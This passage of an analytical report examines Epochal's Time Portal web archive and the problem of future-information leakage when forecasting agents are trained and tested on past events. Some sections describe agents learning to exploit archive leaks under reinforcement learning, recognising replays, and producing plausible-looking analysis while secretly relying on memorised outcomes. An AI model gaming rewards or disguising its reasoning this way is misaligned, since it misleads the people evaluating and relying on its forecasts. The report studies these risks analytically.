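Search engines also change, so the same test can give different results a month later. After testing a model on past questions, Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, wrote that search results shift and that there is always a risk of subtle leakage. The company's *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* explains that it therefore ran its next test on live questions.

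Time Portal stores copies of pages, which keeps out later edits, sidebars and comments as long as the recorded time is when the page was copied. If the archive took some of its dates from the text of the page instead, the edited article about Lehman could still get in. The search engine must also rank pages using only what was known at the time, for example by counting only the links that existed by then. Neither 量子位 nor 雷峰网 describes how Epochal ranks its results.

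The choice of test questions can leak answers even to an agent without web access. If a test in 2026 includes only questions that have already resolved, "Will a person land on Mars before 2040?" can appear only if the answer is yes, because it can't resolve to no until 2040. An agent that knows it is being tested on the past could therefore answer such questions perfectly. Choosing only questions whose deadlines have passed prevents this, because they would have resolved by now whatever the answer.

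### How the index works

Epochal wanted searches of the 1998 web to be as fast as searches of the 2026 web, because a model that practises on millions of past days will send a huge number of searches to every period. Most search engines find recent pages quickly and let old ones take longer. 雷峰网 describes the changes Epochal made to equalise the speeds.

#### Adding versions without changing old ones

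A conventional database of page versions stores when each version began and when it ended. When the newspaper changes its front page at 12:30, the system has to add the new version and then record that the previous one ended at 12:30. If many pages change at once, the system has to make all of these updates in the right order, and mistakes become likely.

Epochal stores only the time when each version of a page began. To find the front page as it was at noon, the system looks up the address and takes the latest version that began by then. Old records never have to change, so the store is append-only. The new design removed about half of the complicated version-tracking code and made lookups about twice as fast, with no loss of precision.

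This design also makes it easy to add old copies found later. If Epochal acquires a copy of the front page from 11:45, it can add the record, and a request for noon will then return that copy instead of the 11:20 one. But these additions can change the result of the same replay from one month to the next, so anyone comparing two models should run both on the same edition of the archive. Because records have no end times, a page that its owner deleted in 2003 would appear to be online on every later date unless the archive adds a record of its disappearance.

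#### Searching thin and crowded years

A search must return pages that contain the right words and that existed by the chosen moment. The year determines which of these two conditions the system should apply first.

Time Portal chooses whether to filter pages first by date or by search word, depending on how many pages the period has. Suppose the archive holds a trillion pages, of which 20 billion contain the word "election" and only 10 million date from before 1999. For an "election" search set in 1998, starting with the word produces 20 billion pages, nearly all of them too recent, while starting with the date leaves only 10 million to check for the word. For a search set in late 2026, almost every page meets the date condition, so the system should start with the word.

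Time Portal makes a similar adjustment for vector search, which finds pages by meaning. A neural network turns each page and query into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent can find an article about a "lender in distress" by searching for "bank close to failure". Comparing a query with every page in a huge archive would take too long, so most systems use an approximate method that examines only the most promising part.

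That shortcut works badly for early years. If one page in 100,000 dates from before 1999, and the system fetches the 1,000 closest pages from all years before checking their dates, it would keep an average of 0.01 pages per search. About 99 searches in 100 would return nothing, even if good matches existed. When a period has few enough pages to make it practical, Time Portal therefore compares the query with every one of them.

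Vector search may also leak information about the future, even when results are filtered by date. If the network that turns text into numbers was trained on text written after 2008, it has probably learned to associate Lehman Brothers with bankruptcy. A search for "bank close to failure" might then favour articles about Lehman over equally relevant articles about its rivals. Every result would be a genuine page from before noon on that Sunday, but the order would reflect what happened later. Epochal could measure this effect by taking pairs of companies that had received similar coverage by a given date, one of which later failed, and checking whether the search engine ranks the company that failed first more than half the time.

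#### Merging near-copies with MinHash

Thousands of websites may carry the same news agency report, each with its own headline and byline. If Epochal couldn't recognise these copies, they would fill the index and crowd other pages out of the results. It finds them with MinHash, a method that the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997 to detect near-copies on the web.

MinHash first cuts each text into short overlapping runs of words. With runs of two words, "Lehman shares fell again on Friday" gives "Lehman shares", "shares fell", "fell again", "again on" and "on Friday". If another site has "sharply" instead of "again", three of its five runs are the same. The two sentences contain seven different runs in total and share three, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43.

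A formula called a hash function then turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program keeps only the smallest number from each text. Each of the seven runs is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two texts' smallest numbers match exactly when that run is one of the three that both texts contain, so the chance of a match is 3 in 7, which equals the similarity.

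One match could easily be luck, so the program repeats this with many hash functions. With 128 of them, the share that produce a match is typically within about four percentage points of the true similarity. The program thus reduces each page, however long, to 128 numbers, which are much quicker to compare than the texts.

Comparing every pair among a trillion pages would still be hopeless. Programs usually get around this by splitting the numbers into groups and comparing two pages only if they agree on an entire group. With 16 groups of eight numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 will agree on at least one group more than 99.9% of the time, while a pair with a similarity of 0.5 will do so only about 6% of the time. (Epochal's own settings may be different.)

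According to 量子位, Epochal made the code that computes these fingerprints about ten times as fast on a single processor core by rewriting it in Rust. Epochal also saves a new version of a page only when the main text has changed, ignoring new punctuation or a new border around the page. 雷峰网 reports that these measures removed nearly half of the material.

For forecasting, however, a tiny change can matter more than the rest of the page. Suppose a 500-word report on a central bank's meeting gives the new interest rate as 4.25%, and an editor later corrects it to 4.00%. The report has 496 runs of five words, and the correction changes only five of them. The similarity is 491 ÷ 501, or 0.98, so a program would normally treat the corrected version as a copy. If the archive throws that version away, the agent will read the wrong rate. If the archive keeps it but files it under the earlier time,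 the agent will see the correction before anyone made it. An archive for forecasters therefore needs a rule that treats changed figures as real changes, however similar the rest of the text is.

When several sites publish the same text, the archive can store it once, as long as it keeps a separate time for each address. If a news agency published a report at 11:00 and another site reprinted it at 13:00, an agent at noon should be able to read the original but shouldn't find the reprint.

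### What the archive holds and where it came from

量子位 reports that the archive covers 1996 to 2026 and holds more than a trillion historical pages, from more than seven trillion web addresses that Epochal tracks. That is roughly one stored page for every seven addresses. A large share of the addresses are probably empty, but not necessarily six in seven, because one stored text may stand for many copies. The archive is precise to the minute only for busy sites, and copies of most pages could be much further apart.

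Early coverage is thin in any web archive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wayback Machine*, an article from around the service's launch in October 2001, calls the Internet Archive's first years of cataloguing "fairly spotty" and says the whole collection held just over 10 billion pages after about five years' work. Epochal's crawler can fetch more than that in a day, according to 量子位. If Epochal has about as many pages from 1996 to 2001 as the Internet Archive had then, they make up about 1% of Epochal's trillion pages.

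The publicity picture in Le Monde Informatique is set to 31 December 1995. If the archive begins in 1996, an agent sent to that date would find no pages under Time Portal's strict rule and would have to forecast the chess match from memory. The picture may only be meant to show what the product looks like, or the archive may include a few earlier pages. Either way, an agent sent to the mid-1990s would have access to very little of what a person could read then, most of which was on paper.

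The crawler can only copy a page as it is on the day it visits, so it can't collect a website's front page from 14 September 2008. At 10 billion pages a day, it could collect a trillion pages in 100 days, close to the 90 days the team spent building Time Portal, but they would all be recent versions. Epochal's founders were still at xAI at the start of 2026, so somebody else must have made nearly all of the older copies at the time.

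Constantin reports that Epochal has not said how it gathered the archive or whether the pages are licensed. The archive starts in 1996, the year the Internet Archive began collecting pages, but this doesn't show that Epochal's pages came from there, because other organisations have also crawled the web.

The source of the archived pages matters for accuracy as well as for law. Archives differ in how often they copied a page and how they recorded the time, so judging how far to trust a replay of 2008 requires knowing whose timestamps it uses. The archive's gaps also depend on who made the copies. A collection that mostly covers large English-language news sites would give an agent a distorted view of an election in Indonesia.

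Copyright claims could shrink the archive. Epochal offers businesses a paid service built on pages that other people wrote. If publishers objected and the company had to remove their articles, a model trained next year on the web of March 2020 would have access to fewer newspapers than one trained this year. Customers who want to repeat an old test would need to know which pages had been removed.

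### The test on 347 questions

Epochal's test had four runs. In the first, agents used the live web to forecast the questions before the outcomes were known. A few weeks later, when the answers were known, Epochal had agents forecast the same questions under three conditions and compared the error on each question with that in the first run. The table shows the results as 量子位 reports them.

| Web access in the repeat run | Size of the errors | Correlation with the original errors |
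|---|---|---|
| Time Portal, set to the moment of the original forecast | Much like the original | 0.98 |
| Today's web | Almost zero | 0.16 |
| None | Clearly larger | 0.49 |

The two other conditions help interpret the result. Agents with today's web had almost no error because they could look up the answers, so if Time Portal had let in much of the later web, its agents' errors would have shrunk too. Agents without web access made larger errors, which shows that the questions couldn't be answered well without news. If Time Portal had been missing most of the relevant pages, its agents' errors would have been closer to theirs.

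Even without the web, the correlation was 0.49. Some of this comes from the model's general knowledge, which was the same in each run, and some comes from the questions, since a surprising outcome gives almost every forecaster a large error, whatever they read. Time Portal therefore accounts for only the rise from 0.49 to 0.98.

A correlation can be turned into a typical difference between forecasts. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the errors and *r* the correlation. If the errors vary equally in both runs, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

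*s* × √(2(1 − *r*)).

Suppose an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and *s* is 0.25. With *r* at 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the replayed forecast would typically differ from the live one by about five percentage points. Language models often vary that much when they answer the same question twice, so the match is impressive. With *r* at 0.49, the two forecasts would typically differ by about 25 points.

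The result also limits how many answers could have leaked. If the replay was otherwise perfect, but the agent found the answers to three or four of the 347 questions and its error on each fell from 0.5 to zero, that would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.98 under the same assumptions. Large leaks therefore probably affected no more than about 1% of the questions.

However, the correlation could miss a small, steady advantage in the replay. If live errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 became 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the replay, the correlation would be 1 even though the agent's error had halved. Comparing the average error in each run would show the difference. 量子位 reports that the agents in Time Portal neither saw future answers nor missed important information, but neither it nor 雷峰网 gives the averages.

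Much of the agreement between the two runs might come from agents copying market prices. All 347 questions came from Kalshi and Polymarket, where prices are public. If the agents could see the prices in both runs, their forecasts might largely agree as long as the archive had an accurate copy of one page per question, even if it was missing many others. Epochal could test this by blocking the markets' pages and any other page that quotes their prices, then running the comparison again.

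#### Why the result does not extend to 1998

The test covered only a few recent weeks, the easiest period to reproduce accurately from an archive. Epochal's crawler may well have been copying pages while the agents made their original forecasts. The sandbox could run current software, and the model's training data didn't include the outcomes, as long as its training cutoff came before them. A replay of 1998 has far fewer pages, copied by other people at longer intervals. It also needs a much older computer system, and the model's training data includes accounts of what happened next.

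Nobody can repeat the test for 1998, because no AI agents made forecasts then. But Epochal could delete copies from its recent archive at random until it was as sparse as the archive for 1998, then replay the 347 questions. If the correlation stayed at 0.95, thin coverage would seem to be a minor problem. If it fell towards the 0.49 that agents got without the web, most of the archive's early years would be of little use for practice. Random deletion would be a generous test, because early crawlers didn't miss pages at random and left out some kinds of site almost entirely.

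Leaks in the archive would also matter far more in training than they did in the test. The agents in the test had no particular reason to look for leaks, but reinforcement learning would reward a model for finding them. Leaks on 1% of questions hardly change an average over 347 questions, but over ten million practice questions they would give the model 100,000 chances to learn to find leaks. Epochal would need to check for leaks again after training, preferably by reading what the model did on the questions where its confidence rose most suddenly.

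The result supports using Time Portal to compare agents on recent questions, though it is not evidence of forecasting skill. If live and replayed forecasts differ only randomly, by about five points, then by MacKay's rule the average Brier score over 347 questions should change by no more than about 0.005. A developer could therefore get nearly the same score by replaying last month's questions as by forecasting live and waiting a month for the outcomes.

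### Rival archives

Time Portal's sandbox goes further than a search tool, and 雷峰网 calls it the first true point-in-time environment for agents, though other companies also sell or publish frozen versions of the web. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a product called Time Machine that returns stored copies from up to 365 days back at standard prices, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (2026), the notes to a podcast on software testing.

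A year is short compared with Epochal's 30 years, but a replay works best on the most recent year because pages are plentiful and many of the events are too recent to be in the model's training data. A year may be all a developer needs to test a new model, but for training it includes at most one American presidential election and perhaps no financial crisis.

Perplexity checked the replayed pages but did not compare replayed forecasts with live ones. Its automated checks found a snapshot date on nearly 99% of pages and information from after the chosen date on fewer than 0.5%. An agent reads many pages for each question, however. If 0.5% of pages leaked later information, independently, an agent that read 50 pages would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one leak. Most leaks probably wouldn't contain the answer, so the share of forecasts affected should be much smaller. It is hard to know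 whether the roughly 1% of pages without a snapshot date belong in the replay.

On questions from Polymarket, agents scored 0.94 with the live web and 0.77 with Time Machine (higher is apparently better). The drop shows that Time Machine kept out much of what made the questions easy, but showing that it kept out everything would require knowing what the agents would have scored before the events. Epochal's test includes that comparison, while Perplexity has published a direct count of leaked pages. Each company would learn something from running the other's check on its own archive.

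FutureSearch's Bench to the Future avoids having to reconstruct the past, because the company saves the pages in advance. The second version, BTF-2, has 1,417 yes-or-no questions, mostly about geopolitics, regulation and economics. People or programs wrote them before the outcomes were known. FutureSearch says its method guarantees that nothing from the future can leak. This guarantee is stronger than any audit, because a page saved before an event can't describe how it turned out. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes the company's newer benchmark, which has 1,907 questions, 392 of which ask for a number instead of a yes or no.

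Saving pages in advance has a drawback for Epochal's plan, because nobody can now do it for 2008. It also limits the agent to pages that somebody expected to be useful. An agent with an unusual idea, such as checking the delivery times of a company's suppliers, may find that nobody saved the relevant page. This is a bigger problem for training than for a benchmark, because a model trained on such a collection may learn that unusual ideas never help.

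Keenable, which sells web search to AI developers, offers historical page snapshots under the name Time Machine, which Perplexity also uses. Keenable's ordinary search index covers more than 100 billion documents. General Reasoning has a rival tool called BackSearch. A developer can compare these archives directly instead of relying on each company's account of its own product. They could have the same agent forecast the same recent questions with each archive. If the agent did much better with one, they could check the pages it read there for anything that gave the answer away.

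## When the model already remembers what happened

Epochal's publicity picture shows an agent sent back to 31 December 1995 and asked about a computer's ability to beat a chess champion. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov 41 days later, as Carlini (2026) recounts in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*. Time Portal can hide every page about Deep Blue, but changing the archive cannot erase what the agent's language model learned about it in training. When such later information reaches the forecast through the model, it is called memory leakage.

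Suppose the question is whether a computer will win a game against the world chess champion by the end of 1996. A careful forecaster at the time might have said 20% and received a Brier penalty of 0.64 when Deep Blue won one. A model that remembers that win can assign 99% and receive almost no penalty, without weighing any evidence about computers or chess.

### What Epochal has said about memory

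The founders complain that today's models already know how things turned out. This complaint also describes memory leakage, and it applies to any existing model that Epochal might test on past events.

Epochal's public answer deals with what the agent can look up. Neither Constantin nor Le Monde Informatique mentions a method for dealing with what the model remembers. 雷峰网 says Epochal chose to cut off outside sources first because nobody can remove a model's memories. The same article says an agent in Time Portal has no way to cheat, but that can only be true of cheating by search.

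Epochal's test on 347 questions doesn't settle the matter either, because the events were probably too recent for the agents to remember. A similar test on questions from 2015 would show how much memory helps. Agents without web access should do far better on those questions than on new ones of the same kind.

### How much models remember

The most direct way to measure memory is to ask a model for facts without giving it any sources, then see whether its accuracy drops sharply after the training cutoff. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) did this with economic and financial data. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, could give the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on some dates, unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point, and precise quarterly figures for economic output. On other dates it made large errors, with no obvious pattern. The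 paper found no recall of figures from after the cutoff, so the earlier accuracy must have come from memory rather than an ability to guess the figures.

Models recall some kinds of data better than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall quarterly unemployment and consumer prices fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but it did much worse on growth in economic output, which is more volatile.

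Patchy memory is harder to correct for than complete memory, because a tester can't tell which answers to throw out. Lopez-Lira and colleagues say that forecasting ability is "non-identified" when the model has seen the outcomes, meaning that the results could come from real skill or from memory. The table shows three imaginary models with the same Brier score on old questions. For simplicity, each model gets a perfect score on the questions whose answers it remembers.

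| Answers remembered | Score on the other questions | Score on old questions | Score on next month's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 44% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The model in the last row has no forecasting skill. It assigns 50% whenever it hasn't memorized the answer, yet it looks as good as the model in the first row on the old questions.

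A tester could ask each model what happened and discard the questions it answers correctly, but this would catch only some of what the model remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call any evidence of memorization a lower bound on what the model has stored. A model that can't give Lehman Brothers' share price on a particular day may still associate the name with collapse, and that association is enough to improve a forecast.

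*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's apparent predictive power comes from memorization. In a simplified version, a tester could sort old questions by how well the model recalls other facts about the same company and month. If the model's forecasts are accurate only where its recall is strong, memory probably explains the accuracy.

Revisions to official statistics allow another check. Suppose a government first reports growth of 2.0% for a quarter and changes the figure to 3.0% two years later. An economist asks the model to act as an analyst on the day of the first report. If its estimates lean towards the later figures across many quarters, it is using information that no analyst had at the time.

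### Why telling a model to forget is unreliable

Telling a model to ignore everything that happened after a certain date, such as 31 December 1995, may not stop it from using what it remembers. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried instructions of this kind, the models' forecasts stayed about as accurate as their recall.

To follow the instruction, a model has to know which of its memories are from after that date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested a related skill by having models put events they already knew about in order. As the lists grew longer, the models got the whole order right much less often, although they still placed most neighbouring events correctly. When the models had to select certain events before sorting them, most failures came from the selection step. GPT-5 made no mistakes at medium or high reasoning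 effort, so current models can probably sort a list of dated events reliably.

Small errors about dates can still matter. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study in which language models remembered roughly when economic statistics came out but were sometimes off by several days. If the replay stops on the 12th and a figure came out on the 14th, a model that dates it to the 11th may use it as if it were already public.

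Even with perfect dating, the model would still have the harder task of working out what it would have believed without the later facts, which have shaped many of its other beliefs. After reading thirty years of articles about strong chess programs, it will find the arguments for computers in a 1995 magazine more convincing than readers did at the time. People have the same difficulty, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Once they know how something ended, they overestimate how predictable it was, even when they try to set the knowledge aside.

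### How an agent can recognise a replay

The sandbox hides the real date so that an agent won't notice the simulation and answer from memory. 雷峰网 says an agent inside it can't tell a replay from the real past.

That seems wrong for any model whose memory extends beyond the date on the clock. In live use, the current date always comes after everything in the model's training text. In a replay of 1995, the model remembers three decades of events after that date. It can recognise the replay by comparing the clock with its memory, even if the version of Linux is convincing.

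Replays of dates close to the cutoff are harder for models to detect, because models can often identify only roughly where their own knowledge ends. A model with a cutoff of January 2026 might fail to identify a replay of December 2025 as a replay. *LLMs Don’t Know What They Know* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well models can identify the limits of their knowledge in financial tests on past data.

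After a million practice sessions, each with a forecasting question and an archive that often fails to return a page, an agent could also learn to recognise a replay without checking any dates. If a customer's live question later looks the same, an agent in the habit of searching its memory for the outcome might seem to find one for an event that hasn't happened, and then forecast it with great confidence.

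Hiding the date also can't stop leakage that happens without deliberate recall. The learned link between Lehman and bankruptcy affects a forecast whether or not the model has worked out the year. A better sandbox may reduce deliberate recall, but it doesn't remove such links from the model.

### Using only events after the training cutoff

The safest remedy is to ask only about events after the model's training data ended, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no recall of such events. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) notes that live benchmarks rely on the same principle.

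Memory leakage rules out almost all of the archive in Epochal's plan. If a model's training data end on 1 January 2026, only the 327 days from then until Epochal's launch on 24 November are free of leakage. That is 3% of the roughly 10,957 days in the thirty-year archive. If each question also takes 90 days to resolve, questions starting in the last 90 days have no answers yet, which leaves 237 days, or about 2%.

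Ten million practice questions spread over those 327 days would be about 30,600 a day. Many would depend on the same few events. The period includes one set of American midterm elections and no presidential election.

Newer models shorten the clean period. A model with data up to 1 July 2026 would have only 146 clean days before the launch date, while one with data up to 1 January 2024 would have 1,058, nearly 10% of the archive. An older cutoff may handicap a forecasting agent less than an ordinary chatbot, because the agent looks up recent news anyway. But the developer would have to use an old model or pay to train a new one on old text.

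The cutoff may also be imprecise. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* (Shankar, 2026) tests models' knowledge of different dates to estimate when companies trained them. It describes three stages of training, and later text can enter at any of them. A developer should therefore test for recall near the stated cutoff and leave a margin. A 60-day margin would reduce the 327 days to 267.

### Training models on text up to a date

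A developer can still use the older days by building a model that has never read about them. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two families of models this way, with one model in each family for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT turns text into numbers that other programs can use, while ChronoGPT generates text.

Old text is scarce. For the 1999 models, He and colleagues collected 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, openly available writing from before 2000, while companies train frontier models on trillions. To get more out of this text, the researchers trained ChronoBERT on it dozens of times over. The models are also small. ChronoBERT has 149 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, while the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 they used for comparison has 8 billion.

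ChronoBERT still understands language quite well. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, the 1999 version scored 84.7, against 84.5 for Google's original BERT and 86.3 for Llama 3.1. These scores are encouraging, but GLUE doesn't test whether a model can plan half an hour of research or write a program, as a forecasting agent must.

To look for leaks, He and colleagues had each version of ChronoBERT fill in the name of the president who took office after a given election. The table shows some of the answers.

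| Text up to the end of | 1992 election | 2000 | 2008 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Roosevelt | Roosevelt | Roosevelt | Hoover | Hoover | Washington |
| 2007 | Clinton | Bush | Bush | Bush | Bush | Monroe |
| 2012 | Obama | Obama | Obama | Obama | Obama | Obama |
| 2020 | Clinton | Bush | Obama | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| 2024 | Clinton | Bush | Obama | Trump | Biden | Biden |

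No version correctly named a first-term president who took office after its training text ended. The 2020 version correctly named Trump as the winner in 2024, but the researchers attribute this to a tendency to name recent or famous presidents. The 2007 version gives the best evidence of a model free of later information, because it correctly named the winners in 1992 and 2000 but not in 2008. The 1999 version's errors are weaker evidence because it also failed to name Clinton as the winner in 1992, so its errors about later presidents could come from poor general knowledge.

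*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extended the method to models that follow instructions. Versions trained on text from before each of five elections named none of the winners. The paper warns that errors can still get in, for example through a wrong publication date or possibly through the examples used to teach instruction-following. Those examples would be a greater risk for Epochal, because a model with 1999 knowledge would have to learn to search the web and use a command line, and most of the available teaching examples date from decades later.

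#### Does the leakage always matter?

He and colleagues also used their models to measure how much knowledge of the future helps in one forecasting task. Each day from January 2008 to July 2023, a language model turned the headlines about each company into numbers. A simple statistical model, fitted only to earlier months, used those numbers to predict the next day's share returns. The researchers then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and betting against the tenth with the worst.

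The researchers judged the results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by how much returns vary. Llama 3.1, which was trained on text up to the end of 2023, scored 4.90. ChronoBERT, using only versions trained on text from before each year's news, scored 4.80. Luck could easily explain the difference. Versions of ChronoBERT trained on later text did about as well as earlier ones, and this is a better comparison because those models have the same design. They conclude that leakage was modest in this task.

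This doesn't contradict Lopez-Lira and colleagues, although they did find that memorization extends to the numbers that models produce from text. Few people write about how an ordinary company's shares moved on one Tuesday in 2011, and a model that sees only headlines has few cues for recalling the move. Memory leakage is probably worst for widely discussed events, including Epochal's examples of the financial crisis and Deep Blue's chess match, which thousands of people have written about.

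### Training forward through time

He and colleagues trained the 1999 version, saved a copy, continued training on text from 2000, saved another copy, and so on. ChronoBERT processed 460 billion tokens to reach 1999 and only 65 billion more to reach 2024. Training all 26 versions from scratch on 460 billion tokens each would have taken about 12 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as the series actually used.

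They trained the models only on text, but a developer could add forecasting. A model that has read up to the end of 1999 would forecast events in January 2000, learn from the outcomes, read the news from that month, and move on to February. This comes closest to the founders' idea of an AI that lives through history. It would also make all the days in the archive usable, instead of 3% of them.

However, the model could practise forecasting from each day only once without already knowing what happened next. After it has read about 2009, it can't practise on the 2008 crisis again. The developer could return to a copy saved when training reached 2007, but that copy would lack everything the model had learned since, including any improvement in forecasting. The model also has to train on the years in order, so extra computers couldn't start on 2015 until it had finished 2014. If each year took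 two weeks of training, thirty would take more than a year.

A model can also lose old knowledge as it is trained on new text. The 2012 version of ChronoBERT answered "Obama" for every election, including 1992, although the 2007 version had named Clinton for that year. Larger models would probably forget less.

Epochal's huge archive of dated writing could help with the shortage of old text. If it holds 10 billion pages from before 2002, with 300 usable words each, that is 3 trillion words before removing copies and junk. Much less would remain afterwards, and the early web lacks most of the books and newspapers of its time. Still, what remains might be enough to train a far more capable model than ChronoGPT, provided the dates are right and the company is allowed to train on the text.

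### Removing what the model knows

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it can no longer produce particular facts. It would let the developer start from a frontier model that can already do research. 雷峰网 treats removing a model's memories as impossible. That is probably too strong for a narrow topic, but replaying 1995 would require removing thirty years of history.

Carlini's chess experiment shows that the problem extends beyond the event itself. Carlini ran Stockfish, a modern chess program, on a 200-megahertz Pentium Pro, a processor Intel released in November 1995. Stockfish's estimated rating on that processor is about 3,300, while Kasparov's was just under 2,800. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to win about 95% of the available points. An ordinary desktop computer could therefore have beaten Kasparov before the date of Epochal's question,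 if anyone had known how to write the program.

A developer could erase Deep Blue's name and both match results from a model, but it would still contain the information that a computer needed only better software to beat the world champion. Its forecast would remain far too confident for 1995. Erasing everything about chess programs would fix this, but would leave the model with less information than a well-informed person had at the time.

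The developer would also need a separately altered model for each date, since a replay of 2008 should keep the chess match but not the bank failures. Removing everything after a date could also damage useful skills, because a model learned much of its programming skill from code that people wrote after 2010.

### Disguising names and dates

The last remedy changes the text instead of the model. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach alongside date-limited models. It focuses on entity neutering, in which a language model repeatedly removes whatever would identify a text's subject. The first round might replace "Lehman Brothers" with "the company". If the model can still guess the name from the size of the bank's property losses, the next round removes those too.

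Simple masking, which blanks out names and dates, isn't enough. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could work them out from very little context. Repeated rounds of masking should leave fewer clues, but they also remove more of the evidence, and He and colleagues avoided masking because it can destroy information.

The more unusual an event is, the less evidence a disguised article can keep. "A mid-sized manufacturer reports lower quarterly profits" describes thousands of cases, so an article about one of them can keep most of its details. But only a handful of events fit "a company's computer will play the world champion at a board game". If the article leaves out the board game, the forecaster can no longer look up how well computers had been playing it, which was the best evidence available.

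Disguise works best when the model reads a fixed text, such as a day's headlines, but Time Portal lets agents run their own searches. To disguise a replay of 2008, Epochal would have to rewrite every page an agent might open, using the same false names throughout, without changing which pages a search finds.

### What old days can still teach

Some parts of forecasting don't depend on whether the model remembers the outcome. An agent replaying 1995 can still practise breaking a question into parts, reading the resolution rule and finding comparable cases. A developer could reward those steps directly, for example by checking whether the agent found the results of earlier games between grandmasters and computers. But someone would have to decide in advance what good research looks like, which gives up part of the appeal of grading against real outcomes.

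A reward based on the outcome can train a model to rely on memory instead of careful research, because research sometimes points to the wrong answer and accurate recall never does. In the chess example, the careful forecaster who said 20% would receive a large penalty, while a model that remembered the result would receive almost none. A model trained this way might still write several paragraphs of plausible analysis while taking its final number from memory, which would make its reliance on memory hard to spot.

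The model could also learn to be overconfident. A forecast of 99% scores well when the model remembers the answer. If it carried that confidence over to live events with a true chance of 70%, its expected Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

Choosing questions about obscure events would reduce the problem. A frontier model was probably trained on hundreds of accounts of Lehman's collapse but may have seen nothing about a planning dispute in a small town in 2009. A developer could also ask the model about each event without web access and drop the questions whose answers it seems to remember. Suppose it remembers 200,000 answers out of a million and this check finds 90% of them. Of the 820,000 questions left, the model could still answer 20,000, or 2.4%, from memory.

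Detecting what a model remembers is difficult. Membership inference attempts to determine from a model's responses whether a particular text was in its training data, and *MemGuard-Alpha* examines the limits of using it to filter financial forecasts. Detection is most likely to miss questions whose outcomes the model remembers only vaguely.

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff would show whether training on past events had taught it to forecast or to recall. Suppose training improves its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.12 on 2010 questions that were not used in training, but only from 0.20 to 0.19 on questions from after the cutoff. Most of the gain on the 2010 questions would then come from recall, and a customer asking about next year would get only the 0.01 improvement.

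## Using real outcomes to train a forecaster

Epochal has not published a training method. Other groups have trained models to forecast by rewarding them according to what later happened, then tested them on events too recent to be in their training data. The training usually improves the forecasts, but only modestly, and most of the trained models with published comparisons are still less accurate than market prices.

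### Time as a verifier

In AI training, a verifier is anything that can check a model's answer without human judgment, such as a set of tests for code or the program Lean, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. Epochal gives the passage of time the same role in its phrase "time as the universal verifier."

Real outcomes are a weaker check on reasoning than Lean, though. Lean rejects a proof with any false step, even if the theorem is true. A forecaster's reward depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so someone who says 90% for a silly reason gets the same reward as someone who says 90% for a good one. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that bad reasoning still has about a 50% chance of success on a yes-or-no question. Training can therefore reinforce it.

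*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mantic, which builds forecasting agents, trained a model on about 10,000 questions that had already resolved. This let Mantic train without waiting for new outcomes, although 雷峰网 argues that slow feedback has held back such companies. Training on past questions was therefore an established method by the time Epochal launched. Epochal adds a searchable archive that covers thirty years.

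### Experience without consequences

The founders' complaint that AI has lived through almost nothing resembles an argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning. They argue that models trained on human text will run short of good text and struggle to go beyond what people already know. They expect the next large advances to come from agents that learn from the results of their own actions. For example, a health assistant could follow someone's sleep for months and adjust its advice based on what worked.

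An agent in a replay has only part of this kind of experience. It can choose what to search for and read, which affects what it finds out, but it can't change what happens next. An agent replaying September 2008 may suspect that a government guarantee would save Lehman Brothers, but it can't arrange one to find out, because in the replay Lehman fails on Monday whatever the agent does.

Silver's best-known system, AlphaGo, improved at the board game Go by playing moves and seeing the replies. A replay is more like going through a finished game with the next move covered up. Chess players also practice this way, and it helps, but they never see what would have happened after a different move.

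This limitation matters little for forecasting alone, because most forecasters have no influence over the events they forecast. It even has an advantage, because an agent that could affect events might learn to make its own forecasts come true.

### The training loop

#### Writing the questions

Chandak and colleagues made their training questions from about 248,000 English-language news articles that five outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model read each article and wrote up to three questions that the article answered. For example, the method produced a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, comes from The Guardian's live blog of that day.

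Another model then checked whether the article settled each question, and rejected 60% of the questions. It kept the best one from each article, but over 40% of those contained the answer. The model rewrote these, and a simple text search caught the ones it missed. The researchers then removed questions with numeric answers and questions about events before 2024, which left about 52,000 of the original 745,000.

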